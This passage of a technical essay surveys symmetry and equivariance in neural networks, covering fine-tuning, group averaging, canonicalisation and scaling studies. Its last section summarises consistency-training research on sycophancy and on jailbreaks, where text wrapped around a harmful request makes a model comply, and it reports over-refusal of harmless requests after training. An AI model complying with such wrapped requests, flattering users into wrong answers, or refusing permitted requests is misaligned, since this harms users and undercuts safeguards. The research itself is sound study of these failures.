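If the features have become less invariant on those images, at least part of the problem is in the backbone. If they haven't, the output layer is the more likely cause. The engineers can check by freezing the fine-tuned backbone and training a new output layer on patches in every orientation. If the labels then become stable, replacing the output layer may be enough, which takes much less compute than retraining the whole model.

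However, stable labels would not prove that the features are invariant. Kvinge and colleagues point out that a whole network can be invariant even if neither its backbone nor its output layer is. For instance, a rotation might swap two features, and an output layer that adds them would give the same answer either way. The new output layer might have learned to compensate this way, so the engineers also need to measure the features.

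In the experiments of Biscione and Bowers, the fall in the invariance metric shows that some of the loss was in the features, but the output layer may also have contributed to the drop to 79.56% on ShapeNet objects. It had trained further on objects in one place and may have come to rely on features specific to that position. Training a new output layer on shifted objects would have separated the two effects.

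### What decides the outcome

Whether a network keeps its learned invariance to rotation during fine-tuning depends most on whether the new data still vary in orientation. If patches appear in every orientation with the same labels, either naturally or through augmentation, training rewards invariance. If the patches are all upright, the network may stay invariant, but only because the weights that produce the invariance happen not to change much.

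When the fine-tuning data are varied, larger weight changes give a network more opportunity to acquire the invariance it needs, as the networks of Speicher and colleagues seem to have done with 2,000 examples. But larger changes put an existing invariance at greater risk when the data are one-sided. A small step size is therefore sensible when the new slides are all upright, but it can hinder a model that has to learn a symmetry it lacks.

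Shen and colleagues trained a molecular model from scratch on a few thousand molecules or fewer and found that varied orientations did not fully make up for the small number of examples. A pretrained model may behave differently, but fine-tuning sets are often this small. Engineers should track invariance on held-out images rather than assume that augmentation has produced it.

The third condition is whether the new task needs the information that the invariance discards. If the correct label depends on orientation, fine-tuning should make the network sensitive to it, and augmentation that keeps the labels fixed would be a mistake. If orientation predicts the label only because of how one laboratory prepares its slides, augmentation removes the shortcut. The training loss is the same in both cases, so someone who knows how the laboratory produced the data has to decide which applies.

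For the hospital with upright slides, the simplest precaution is to leave random rotations on during fine-tuning. If the engineers can't do that, perhaps because they have only stored features or no program can generate the transformation, they can freeze the backbone, fine-tune only its last layers, or penalise changes to the weights. Nordenfors and Flinth penalised distance from the equivariant subspace, but this requires knowing where the subspace is, which is rarely possible for a large pretrained model. Penalising distance from the pretrained weights is easier, but it also restricts changes that the new diagnosis needs.

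## What exact symmetry costs in accuracy, data and computing

A hospital that fine-tunes a G-CNN on upright slides needs none of these precautions, because the network's layers stay equivariant whatever data it is trained on. Yet developers often choose unconstrained networks for problems with an obvious symmetry. The best-known example is AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Its developers found that it did not need built-in rotation symmetry and, as Lippmann and Hamprecht report, left it out to simplify the architecture.

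A network constrained to treat all orientations alike does not need to train on each example in every orientation, which matters if an example requires a biopsy or a long quantum-mechanical calculation. Exact symmetry also matters in physical simulations. An isolated molecule has the same energy whichever way it faces. If a model's predicted energy varied slightly with orientation, the forces derived from it would slightly twist the molecule, which could start to spin from rest. Such errors can build up over a long simulation.

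The case for augmentation is mostly practical. Standard layers consist largely of big matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly, while layers for continuous rotation need more specialised operations. Joshi (2025), in *Equivariance is dead, long live equivariance?*, calls this a "hardware lottery", in which the fit between an architecture and the available hardware decides which ideas succeed. Lippmann and Hamprecht add that constrained networks can be hard to optimise and have less standardised training recipes. An unconstrained network can also fit data that have the symmetry only approximately.

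### How many examples a symmetry saves

In theory, building in a symmetry group with n members should cut the number of training examples needed by a factor of about n, because each example stands for all of its transformed copies. Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, tested this on points in a ring, labelled in a pattern of n petals that repeats every 1/n of a turn. The equivariant model ran a small network on all n rotated copies of a point and averaged the outputs. With twelve petals, it reached 80% accuracy with 400 training points, while an ordinary network of the same size needed 6,400.

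The 16-fold saving in training data is a rough figure because Adly tried only training sets that doubled in size each time, and in a repeat of the experiment the equivariant model needed 1,600 points. In tests of seven group sizes, the more cautious of two 95% intervals for how fast the saving grows with size included zero. The equivariant model also saved little or no computing, since it processed every point twelve times.

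Adly trained another network on all n copies of each point, averaging their outputs before computing the loss, and tested it on single copies. In the main experiment, it never reached 80% with three or more petals. When it also averaged over the copies at test time, it needed exactly as many examples as the equivariant model, because the two models then did the same computation.

Little of this applies to ordinary augmentation, which computes the loss for each copy separately. When the loss is computed on the average of the outputs, only that average has to be right, and the output for any single copy can be wrong. Adly also points out that the equivalence does not extend to G-CNNs, whose inner layers are constrained as well.

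Gerhartz, Lippmann and Hamprecht (2025), in *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization*, gave each atom its own coordinate axes, computed from the positions of its neighbours. The axes rotate with the molecule, so the coordinates that the network receives do not change, and standard layers can process them. On real molecules, the error of these networks fell faster as the training set grew than that of networks trained with augmentation. But the augmented networks had the lower error on small training sets, where built-in symmetry should help most.

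### Comparisons at the same computing budget

Built-in symmetry might matter less when data and computing are plentiful. To test this, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, simulated 400,000 scenes in which three to ten rigid objects fall and collide. They trained two kinds of transformer to predict the objects' next positions from their positions at two earlier moments. One kind was standard, and the other had built-in equivariance to three-dimensional rotations, reflections and shifts. They trained both with budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, trying several network sizes at each budget.

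For the best size at each budget C, the test loss followed these curves:

standard transformer: 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant transformer: 0.14 / C^0.236

The equivariant transformer's loss was about half the standard transformer's throughout this range. That is a large difference, because the first formula implies that the standard transformer needs about 13 times as much computing to halve its loss. The exponents are too uncertain to tell whether the gap would eventually close.

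But these budgets are measured in operations rather than hours. The equivariant transformer used the processors less efficiently, and two models with the same number of operations could differ as much as tenfold in training time. With existing code, its slower training could therefore cancel most of its advantage.

Brehmer and colleagues also fixed the computing budget at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the number of distinct examples. With few examples, each repeated thousands of times, the standard transformer did much worse than the equivariant one, but augmentation closed the gap. When there were enough examples to use each only once, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant transformer still did better. Augmentation made up for a shortage of data, but not for the standard transformer needing more computing.

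Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the gap widens with scale. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million examples to predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms. The loss again fell as a power of the computing budget, but this time the exponents clearly differed:

| Network | Geometric features | Exponent | Loss left after ten times the computing |
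|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Raw positions | 0.142 | 72% |
| EGNN | Arrows | 0.173 | 67% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles | 0.255 | 56% |
| eSEN | Higher-order tensors | 0.403 | 40% |

The gap also widened when training was measured in hours on the same hardware. When the unconstrained network trained for 100 passes on 1% of the data, augmentation prevented overfitting but left the exponent at about 0.14.

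Symmetry alone cannot explain the differences in exponent. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all have rotation symmetry built in, yet EGNN's exponent is closer to the unconstrained network's than to the other two. Richer geometric features seem to matter more than the symmetry alone. The unconstrained network may also have been a weak baseline. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found standard transformers unstable at scale on this task, so they used a simpler network that passes messages between atoms. Brehmer and colleagues compared two transformers, which may be partly why they found similar exponents.

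### When the output has to turn with the input

Whether built-in equivariance or learned invariance does better can also depend on the type of task. *Equivariance versus Augmentation for Spherical Images* (Gerken, Carlsson and colleagues, 2022) used handwritten digits projected onto a sphere to compare ordinary convolutional networks trained on randomly rotated digits with equivariant networks trained only on unrotated ones.

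Augmentation was enough for naming the digit. An ordinary network with 5 million weights reached 97.49% accuracy after 26 hours of training, while the equivariant network reached 97.64% in 15 hours with 150,000 weights. The equivariant network's training steps were each slower, but it needed far fewer examples.

Augmentation did not match built-in equivariance at marking which pixels belong to the digit. The score was the overlap between the predicted and correct areas, divided by their combined area. An equivariant network with 204,000 weights scored 78.28%, while ordinary networks with up to 5.5 million weights levelled off well below that, even with 1.2 million training images. However, once trained, the equivariant network took 111 milliseconds per image, compared with 5.9 for an ordinary network of about the same size.

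Besides lacking rotation symmetry, the ordinary networks were handicapped by their input, a flat map of the sphere that stretches shapes near the poles. Rotating the sphere therefore distorted the digit as well as moving it. Gerken and colleagues chose these networks to isolate the limits of augmentation, and suggest testing networks adapted to the sphere.

Augmentation can work even when the output has to rotate with the input. Nowara, Rackers and colleagues found in *Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?* (2025) that VoxMol, a convolutional network that removes noise from three-dimensional grids of atoms, learned to rotate its output with the molecule even from 1% of its training data. They also built an equivariant version, but it trained so slowly that they limited it to 0.5 million weights. One pass through the data still took 90 minutes, compared with two hours for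 the full VoxMol, which has about 200 times as many weights.

The researchers then used the networks to generate new molecules from a known one, the seed. They kept the seed in one orientation in one test and rotated it in another:

| Network | Weights | Stable molecules: fixed seed / rotated seed | Unique molecules: fixed seed / rotated seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoxMol | 111 million | 72% / 71% | 57% / 57% |
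| VoxMol | 28 million | 67% / 64% | 77% / 81% |
| VoxMol | 7 million | 53% / 49% | 90% / 92% |
| Equivariant version | 0.5 million | 41% / 41% | 95% / 95% |

The full VoxMol generated many more stable molecules than the equivariant version, but also more duplicates. Network size probably explains much of both differences, because the smaller VoxMol networks were closer to the equivariant version on both measures. Rotating the seed changed the results of the two smaller VoxMol networks by two to four points, a small change compared with the spread of the results.

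### The loss penalty and the efficiency gap

Shen and colleagues propose a general way to choose between constrained and unconstrained models. An unconstrained model has a loss penalty, the part of its loss due to imperfect symmetry. A constrained model has an efficiency gap, because its training steps take longer and may each reduce the loss by less. The better choice is the model whose disadvantage adds less to the loss in a fixed amount of training time. In their molecular models the penalty soon became small, whereas equivariant models for three-dimensional rotation can be 10 to 100 times slower, partly because their code is less optimised.

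Suppose that imperfect symmetry accounts for 2% of the loss, and that loss depends on computing as it did for the standard transformer of Brehmer and colleagues. An exactly symmetric but otherwise identical model would have a 2% lower loss if it trained at the same speed. It would lose that advantage if it trained 8% more slowly, and if it trained ten times more slowly, its loss would be about 80% higher than the unconstrained model's.

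This trade-off helps explain why built-in symmetry is uncontroversial for some tasks where the efficiency gap is small. To predict an invariant quantity such as a molecule's energy, for example, a network can use the distances between atoms, which are quick to compute and don't change under rotation. Similarly, a transformer becomes exactly equivariant to the order of its inputs if its designers leave out the labels that mark each input's position.

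But the loss penalty can understate the benefit of a constraint, because it measures only what a trained network would gain from averaging its predictions over all orientations. A constrained network may also learn the task faster, since whatever it learns in one orientation applies in all the others. Imperfect symmetry could explain the twofold difference that Brehmer and colleagues found only if it made up about half of the standard transformer's loss. They did not measure its share, but half would be far more than Shen and colleagues found in trained models.

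Ngo and Ravanbakhsh provide more direct evidence by averaging their unconstrained network's predictions over several rotations. This lowered the loss by a constant factor but left the scaling exponent unchanged, so imperfect symmetry in the network's output did not cause its slower improvement with scale.

The digit classifier of Moskalev and colleagues seemed to learn separate features for each orientation. VoxMol's internal features also depend on orientation. Nowara and colleagues suggest that VoxMol may need more weights because it learns the same thing repeatedly.

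Faster designs can narrow the efficiency gap. The exactly equivariant networks of Gerhartz and colleagues ran four to five times as fast as Equiformer, a widely used equivariant network, but were less accurate on all four molecular properties tested. For one electronic energy, their average error was 19 to 21 thousandths of an electronvolt, compared with Equiformer's 14. Lippmann and Hamprecht warn that the axes can suddenly change direction when an atom's surroundings are nearly symmetric, so a tiny change in a molecule's shape might abruptly change the prediction.

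### When the new task contradicts the symmetry

In all these comparisons, the task really had the symmetry that the designers built in. A model's next task may not. Suppose the hospital reuses the backbone of its G-CNN, including the final pooling step, to read the printed specimen numbers on its slides. In many typefaces, a 9 is a 6 turned by 180°. Let x be an image of a 6, r the half-turn and y the image of a 9. For an invariant backbone b and any head h,

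y = rx

b(y) = b(rx) = b(x)

h(b(y)) = h(b(x)).

The network gives both digits the same label, whichever head the engineers train. Full fine-tuning doesn't help either, because the second line holds for every setting of the backbone's weights. If 6s and 9s are equally common, the network misclassifies at least half of them.

Rotation invariance causes less confusion between handwritten 6s and 9s, because a handwritten 9 is rarely an exact half-turn of a 6. Gerken and colleagues designed their classifier to be invariant to every rotation of the sphere and took no special precautions for these two digits. The two digits make up about a fifth of the images, so the classifier's accuracy could hardly have exceeded 90% if it had been unable to distinguish them. It reached 97.64%, so it must have used small differences in their shapes.

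A network that has merely learned the invariance can unlearn it. Take a layer that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two sensor readings, with both weights at 1 after pretraining, so that swapping the readings changes nothing. The new task requires an output of 1 for (1, 0) and −1 for (0, 1). Gradient descent leaves w₁ at 1 and moves w₂ to −1, which fits both examples exactly. If the layer must use one weight w for both readings, it outputs w each time, and its loss is

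½(w − 1)² + ½(w + 1)² = w² + 1,

which can never fall below 1. The freedom that puts a learned invariance at risk on upright slides is necessary here.

The problem also arises with scale. *alignment from equivariance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of satellite photographs taken at a fixed scale. A network that treats all scales alike might not be able to distinguish a real truck from a toy one on a lawn. Adly tested a wrong symmetry by averaging over rotations of 0.7 times the correct angle. As the number of petals increased, the amount of data required grew significantly faster for this model than for the correctly constrained one. It also appeared to grow faster than for the ordinary network, but the interval for that comparison included zero.

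### Smaller groups and looser constraints

One remedy is to build in a smaller group that leaves out the harmful transformation. For printed digits, restricting the network from all rotations to quarter-turns does not remove the half-turn, because two quarter-turns make one. Every nontrivial group of exact rotations on a square pixel grid includes the half-turn, so the designers would have to give up rotation symmetry and keep only shifts.

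In other tasks, a useful part of the symmetry remains. In the falling-object scenes, turning everything about the vertical doesn't change how the objects fall, but tipping it on its side does. Brehmer and colleagues note that one could build in only the symmetries that leave the vertical unchanged. They kept the larger group and included the direction of gravity in the input, so the guarantee applies only when gravity turns with the scene. The same approach could work for digits if the input included an arrow u marking the top of the page. The network f would have to give the same answer when a rotation r turns both the image x and the arrow, so f(rx, ru) = f(x, u). Its answer could change when only the image turns, which would let it distinguish a 9 from a 6.

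Designers can also constrain only the early layers, where shared filters are useful because edges and strokes occur at every angle. The unconstrained later layers can then learn which orientations matter. The simplest way to do this in the hospital's G-CNN is to attach the new head before the pooling step, where the orientation maps still differ between a 6 and a 9.

A third option is to relax the constraint, so that the weights can leave the equivariant subspace but incur a penalty for doing so. In the two-sensor example, let the penalty be half its strength λ times the squared distance from the line w₁ = w₂. The best weights have the form (d, −d), and the total loss is

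(d − 1)² + λd², which is lowest at d = 1/(1 + λ).

With no penalty, d is 1 and the layer fits the new task exactly. At a penalty strength of 1, d falls to 0.5, and at 9 it falls to 0.1. The two outputs still have opposite signs, so a classifier that used only the sign would label both inputs correctly.

Relaxed constraints may also make training easier. Shen and colleagues cite a study by Canez and colleagues (2024) in which relaxed networks reached a lower loss than exactly equivariant ones at sharpening images and modelling fluids. But relaxed networks don't guarantee exact equivariance, so engineers who fine-tune one have to measure its invariance, as they would for an unconstrained network.

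## Adding exact symmetry to a pretrained model

Most large pretrained models that a hospital could download have unconstrained layers. Replacing those layers with equivariant ones would mean discarding the pretrained weights. Engineers can instead keep the layers and add the symmetry by changing the model's input and how its output is processed.

### Averaging over the group

The simplest method runs the model on every transformed version of the input, undoes the transformation on each output and averages the results. For a pretrained model M and a group with |G| members, the new model is

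M_G(x) = (1/|G|) Σ g⁻¹M(gx), summed over every g in the group.

In *Equi-Tuning*, Basu, Sattigeri and colleagues (2022) propose fine-tuning a pretrained model while averaging its outputs over transformed copies of each input. A tissue classifier with quarter-turn symmetry would process each patch in all four orientations and average the class scores. A model that outlines tumours would also turn each outline back to the patch's original orientation before averaging.

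To prove that the result is equivariant, transform the input by h and write k = gh, so that g⁻¹ = hk⁻¹:

M_G(hx) = (1/|G|) Σ g⁻¹M(ghx)

= (1/|G|) Σ hk⁻¹M(kx) = h M_G(x).

As in the proof for group convolutions, the sum has the same terms in a different order. The proof holds for any M, provided h acts linearly on the outputs, as turning an outline does. The averaged model is therefore equivariant for any weights, even after fine-tuning on upright slides. But if someone later removes the averaging to save time, they are left with an ordinary network whose weights may have drifted during fine-tuning.

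The timing of the averaging also matters. In the layer for two interchangeable sensors, ten steps of one-sided fine-tuning produced the matrix [[0.349, 0], [0, 1]]. Averaging this over the swap gives the nearest equivariant matrix, [[0.674, 0], [0, 0.674]]. This restores the symmetry but raises the output for (1, 0) from 0.349 to 0.674, further from its target of 0. If the averaging is applied from the start of fine-tuning, both diagonal entries shrink towards zero together, as they do with full augmentation.

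The method needs |G| passes through the model. In a small test by Basu and colleagues, the GPU ran the four passes in parallel, so training VGG-11 took 62 seconds instead of 54, but memory use rose from 2.6 to 6.7 gigabytes. A model that already uses the GPU's full capacity would take about four times as long.

On randomly rotated photographs of ants and bees, AlexNet reached 88.9% accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning, 91.1% with rotated training images and 93.1% with averaging. On CIFAR-10, the figures for DenseNet were 53.5%, 64.1% and 74.3%. The CIFAR-10 networks trained for only one pass through the data, which gave augmentation little time to work. The augmented networks also had no averaging at test time, so some of the gap may come from combining four predictions.

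### When some versions deserve more weight

Averaging also works on language if the symmetry swaps words. SCAN is a dataset of commands such as "jump twice", which a network must translate into actions such as "JUMP JUMP". In one version, the training data include "run twice" but use "jump" only on its own. The symmetry swaps "jump" with "run" in the command and the matching actions in the output. An LSTM, an older type of language network, translated none of the test commands correctly. With averaging and 10,000 further training steps, it got 97.9% right. A network with the symmetry built in, trained from scratch for 200,000 steps, got 98.3% right.

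Without the further training, averaging brought the LSTM to only 7.1% (Basu, Katdare and colleagues, 2023, *Efficient Equivariant Transfer Learning from Pretrained Models*). The original network can translate "run twice" but not "jump twice", and a plain average gives its outputs for both equal weight. Similarly, a network pretrained on upright photographs may produce poor features for the three rotated copies.

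Their remedy is a weighted average:

M_λ(x) = Σ λ(gx) g⁻¹M(gx) / Σ λ(gx),

where a small trained network computes the weight λ(gx) of each version. The weight depends only on the transformed input gx, so the proof of equivariance still works. An extreme form uses only the version with the best score. With the LSTM's own confidence as the score, this raised accuracy to 75.2% without further training. On pretrained image classifiers, though, picking the most confident version did worse than plain averaging, perhaps because those networks can be confidently wrong about turned images. The learned weights did better than both.

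### Demographic symmetry in a language model

The 2022 paper by Basu and colleagues also applied averaging to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Here the transformation g exchanges words such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen", and leaves all other words alone. They call a model fair if

P(gY | gX) = P(Y | X)

for every prompt X and continuation Y. Suppose GPT-2 gives "doctor" a probability of 0.06 after "The man worked as a" and 0.02 after "The woman worked as a". The averaged model runs both prompts each time and gives 0.04 in both cases, without any fine-tuning.

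This did little harm to the model's general ability. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, rose from 23.85 to 24.82 for the gender swap and hardly changed for the swaps of "Black" with "White" and "gay" with "straight". The gender swap is harder because each word must have exactly one partner, but "his" and "him" both correspond to "her". A relaxed version that exempts five pronouns kept perplexity at 23.86, but it does not guarantee equal probabilities for whole sentences.

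The researchers then used an automatic classifier to rate how favourably the generated sentences described people. Averaging narrowed the differences in ratings between groups but did not remove them. With the same random seed, the fully averaged model wrote sentences about a gay man and a straight man that differed only in the words "gay" and "straight". The remaining differences came from the classifier, which sometimes rated these sentences differently.

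A model that treats groups equally can still treat them all badly. In the 2023 paper, Basu and colleagues report that averaging spread negative descriptions from one group to the others, while choosing the continuations with the most favourable ratings made the text both more equal and more positive. The guarantee covers only the listed words, so a first name that suggests a gender can still affect the output. Averaging also removes some correct differences, since the averaged model has to give "pregnant" the same probability after "The man is" as after "The woman is".

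### Turning the input to a standard pose

Canonicalisation avoids most of the extra computation by turning each input to a standard pose before the large model processes it. A function c, the canonicaliser, estimates how far the input is turned from that pose. The program undoes this turn, runs the pretrained model p once, and applies the turn to the output:

f(x) = c(x) p(c(x)⁻¹x).

The canonicaliser has to be equivariant, so that c(gx) = g c(x). Then

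f(gx) = g c(x) p(c(x)⁻¹g⁻¹gx) = g f(x).

This again holds for any weights in p. *Equivariant Adaptation of Large Pretrained Models* (Mondal, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2023) uses a small G-CNN as the canonicaliser, so fine-tuning can't break the canonicaliser's symmetry either. Adding it to the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines objects in photographs, increased the number of weights by 0.3% and the running time by 7.3%.

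The proof does not determine which pose becomes the standard one. A canonicaliser could consistently turn photographs upside down, and the pretrained model would do badly in every orientation. Mondal and colleagues therefore add a loss that trains the canonicaliser to leave the training images as they are, since most of them are upright. *CP$^2$* (2025) uses the same loss to train canonicalisers for fully frozen models. The loss would help little with tissue patches, which have no usual orientation.

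Mondal and colleagues tested canonicalisers of two sizes on SAM and on Mask R-CNN, an older model for outlining objects. The scores measure how well the predicted outlines match the correct ones, and higher is better:

| Model | Canonicaliser | Original images | All four orientations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | None | 45.57 | 27.67 |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.2 million weights | 35.77 | 35.77 |
| Mask R-CNN | 1.9 million weights | 44.51 | 44.50 |
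| SAM | None | 62.34 | 58.78 |
| SAM | 0.2 million weights | 59.28 | 59.28 |
| SAM | 1.9 million weights | 62.13 | 62.13 |

Both canonicalisers made the models almost exactly equivariant, but the smaller one often put images in the wrong pose and lowered Mask R-CNN's score on the original images by ten points. Canonicalisation's advantage over augmentation can also be small. For a pretrained ResNet-50, accuracy on CIFAR-10 in eight orientations was 95.3% with canonicalisation and 94.4% with augmentation over the same eight rotations.

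An ambiguous pose causes a different failure. Suppose the rule is to turn a four-pixel image until its brightest pixel is at the top left. The image with rows 1, 2 and 3, 4 always becomes 4, 3 and 2, 1, whatever its starting rotation. But the image with rows 4, 1 and 2, 4 has two brightest pixels, so both it and its half-turn, with rows 4, 2 and 1, 4, satisfy the rule. If the program keeps the first pose that satisfies the rule, it leaves both versions unchanged. The pretrained model then receives two different images from the same orbit and may label them differently.

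Breaking the tie doesn't fully solve the problem. If one of the bright pixels is slightly brighter, the pose is unique, but a little noise can make the other pixel brighter and turn the standardised image upside down. Methods that choose the best-scoring version have the same weakness, so the 2023 proof by Basu and colleagues assumes a unique best score. *Improved Canonicalization for Model Agnostic Equivariance* (2024) makes the same assumption. Its approach runs a small scoring network on every transformed copy and sends only the chosen one to the large model. The advantage is that the scoring network needs no special architecture.

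Canonicalisation also has trouble with real image rotations, because turning an image pushes its corners out of view and the missing pixels can change the predicted pose. Rahman, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees*, tested canonicalisers on images turned by up to 30°. With a vision transformer, canonicalisation lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 81.7% to 76.5%. On one task that labels every pixel, it raised the equivariance error from 0.04 to 0.45. This error measures how far the class probabilities for a turned image diverge from the turned probabilities for the original. The canonicaliser predicted the rotations poorly. It also chose from a fixed set of rotations, so the guarantee did not cover most of the angles in the test.

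### Limiting the error

Rahman and colleagues propose a softer method that allows limited asymmetry. Before training, they calculate how strongly the transformations affect each direction in a layer's weight space, and discard the directions where the effect exceeds a cut-off b. The layer's weights are then Bθ, where θ is freely trainable and B projects onto the remaining directions. For shifts, this blurs the filter. The layer stays close to exact symmetry when b is near zero and is almost unconstrained when b is large.

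For an invariant layer and rotations in the plane, they prove that

relative error ≤ πb + ε

for every input and every angle. The relative error is the change in the layer's output, divided by the size of the input and by the layer's sensitivity to its input. The term ε comes from an approximation in the proof and does not depend on b. Since the bound holds for any θ, engineers can calculate the part they control before fine-tuning, and one-sided data cannot push the layer past the limit.

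A penalty sets no such limit. In the earlier example, the layer w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ had a penalty on the difference between its weights. With target outputs of 1 and −1 and a penalty strength of 9, the best weights were (0.1, −0.1). With targets of 100 and −100, the same penalty gives (10, −10). Relative to their size, both pairs are as far from invariant as possible, because swapping the readings reverses the sign of the output. A projection that discards the difference between the weights keeps them equal whatever the targets are.

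Nordenfors and Flinth proved that, with full augmentation, a strong enough penalty brings the weights back to the equivariant subspace. But the required strength depends on how far the weights start from the subspace and on the curvature of the loss, which engineers rarely know for a large model. The penalty also works only while it is in the training loss, whereas the projection is part of the layer.

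The bound applies to only one linear layer at a time, and later layers can amplify the error. A loose cut-off permits nearly as much asymmetry as before. In ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the projection reduced the invariance error only from 0.594 to 0.585. Results were better on ImageNet, where the vision transformer's invariance error fell by more than half and its accuracy rose from 81.7% to 82.3% on ordinary photographs and from 77.3% to 80.6% on rotated ones.

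### Constraining only part of a robot model

Large systems often combine several networks, and engineers may be able to constrain only some of them to be equivariant. *EquiVLA* starts from GR00T N1.5, a robot model in which a pretrained vision-language network interprets the scene and a separate component predicts the robot's actions. If the whole scene rotates, the predicted action should rotate with it. The equivariance error is the distance between the action predicted for a rotated scene and the original action rotated by the same amount, averaged over 500 observations and eight rotations.

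| System | Equivariance error | Success on simulated tasks | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.75 | 78.1% | 64 ms |
| Action component constrained | 0.84 | 91.0% | 147 ms |
| Visual features also averaged | 0.28 | 92.6% | 194 ms |

Constraining the action component removed almost nine-tenths of the error. Some remained because the vision-language network is unconstrained. Let v(x) be the visual features of an image x, s the position of the robot's arm, A the action component and g a turn of the scene. The constraint guarantees that A(v, gs) = gA(v, s) when the features v stay the same. But v(gx) differs from v(x), so the action component receives different features when the scene is turned.

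The full system therefore runs the frozen image encoder on all eight rotations of the image, moves each patch's features back to their original position, and averages them. Moving the features back is inexact because 45° turns don't fit the square grid of patches. On a 16 × 16 grid, two successive turns can put up to 31% of the patches in different places than the single combined turn would.

*EquiVLA* bounds the resulting error by the product of three numbers: the mismatch between patch positions, the size of the visual features, and the sensitivity of the action component to those features. Only the mismatch is known in advance. The sensitivity depends on training, so unless the mismatch is zero, the bound does not limit the error before training, whereas a chosen cut-off does.

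The robot was also unreliable in rotated scenes, despite a low equivariance error on rotated images. When the researchers rotated the objects and the arm by 10° in simulation, the original model's success rate on one set of tasks fell from 83.4% to 25.0%, and the full system's fell from 98.0% to 54.4%. The system is symmetric only under rotations in multiples of 45°, and its training demonstrations contained few orientations. The camera also viewed the table at a slant, so rotating the objects did not simply rotate the image.

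## What the comparison suggests about learned safety behaviour

Developers of language models face a problem like the hospital's. They train a model to give honest answers and refuse dangerous requests, and other people then fine-tune it for tutoring, programming or customer service. The safety method that most resembles augmentation is consistency training, which teaches a model to answer a prompt containing irrelevant cues as it would without them.

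*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applies consistency training to two failures. In sycophancy, a model that would otherwise answer correctly gives a wrong answer because the user prefers it. In a jailbreak, text added around a harmful request makes the model comply when it would otherwise refuse. Irpan and colleagues treat the added text as a data augmentation, much as a pathologist's software treats a rotation. The model already responds well to the clean prompt, so that response can serve as the training target for the wrapped prompt, the one with the added text.

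### Matching outputs and matching activations

The output-based version, which Chua and colleagues introduced earlier, is called bias-augmented consistency training (BCT). Before training, the program records the model's response y to a clean prompt p. It then trains the model to produce y when given the wrapped prompt w(p), using the loss

−log P(y | w(p)).

The activation-based version (ACT) compares what happens inside the model before it starts to respond. For every token (a word or part of a word), a language model keeps a list of numbers that each layer updates. If h is this list for the model in training and h₀ is the list for the original model, the loss is

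average of ‖h(w(p)) − h₀(p)‖² over layers and shared tokens.

The shared tokens are those at the end of the prompt, after the point where the two versions differ. Training on every position made the model unstable.

Irpan and colleagues first tested whether matching activations could work. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on wrapped prompts and overwrote its activations with those from the clean prompts. The model then resisted the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. When they overwrote only a single layer, it resisted 65% of the time.

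They went on to train four Gemma models, with 2 to 27 billion weights, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger commercial model. One baseline, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the response to the clean prompt more likely relative to the response the model now gives to the wrapped one. The other is ordinary fine-tuning on responses from an older model. For Gemini 2.5 Flash the results were:

| Training | Resists a wrong suggestion | General knowledge (MMLU) | Complies with wrapped harmful requests | Answers harmless requests that look harmful |
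|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 90.3% | 67.8% | 98.1% |
| Older model's responses | 81.4% | 66.4% | 11.2% | 87.5% |
| DPO | 73.0% | 89.6% | 3.5% | 63.8% |
| ACT | 86.7% | 87.8% | 52.2% | 95.2% |
| BCT | 89.2% | 89.1% | 2.9% | 73.1% |

The first two columns of results come from models trained against sycophancy, and the last two from models trained against jailbreaks. Gemini had little sycophancy to remove, so it improved less than Gemma 3 27B, which resisted wrong suggestions 67.8% of the time before training, 79.5% after BCT and 80.1% after ACT.

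BCT worked far better than ACT against jailbreaks, but it also made Gemini refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests in the last column. Those 105 requests were chosen because they look harmful, so the figure overstates the effect on ordinary users. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of such requests to the training data would reduce these refusals, though they did not test this.

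The two versions also changed the model differently. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT made the responses to clean and wrapped prompts more alike, while the activations for the two kinds of prompt moved further apart. VoxMol, the molecular model, similarly learned to give nearly equivariant outputs without equivariant internal features.

### Ignoring a cue and judging it

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, added versions that match other internal quantities, such as the attention pattern (how much each token draws on every other token). They also trained against four more failures, including taking on a harmful persona that the prompt suggests and producing distressed replies after a user keeps rejecting the model's answers. BCT greatly reduced all four.

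The effects on other failures were harder to predict. In Gemma 3 27B, BCT against distress lowered the average distress score from 4.50 to 0.54 but raised compliance with harmful requests from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model learned to stay calm and keep engaging, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request. BCT against jailbreaks cut a measure of sycophancy by more than half, but in this model it did not reduce jailbreaks (51%, up from 49%).

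Most evaluations of consistency training use only cues that point to a wrong answer. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) also tested correct cues. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with BCT, ACT, attention matching and rate matching. Rate matching uses reinforcement learning to make the model give the suggested answer about as often with the cue as without it.

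The models were tested on questions they had got wrong without help, with either the correct answer or another wrong one suggested to them. BCT reduced the rate at which Gemma followed wrong suggestions from 57% to 5%, and correct ones from 62% to 6%. ACT reduced Llama's rates from 57% to 15% for wrong suggestions and from 66% to 18% for correct ones. The other combinations gave similar results, so the models had learned to discount suggestions in general.

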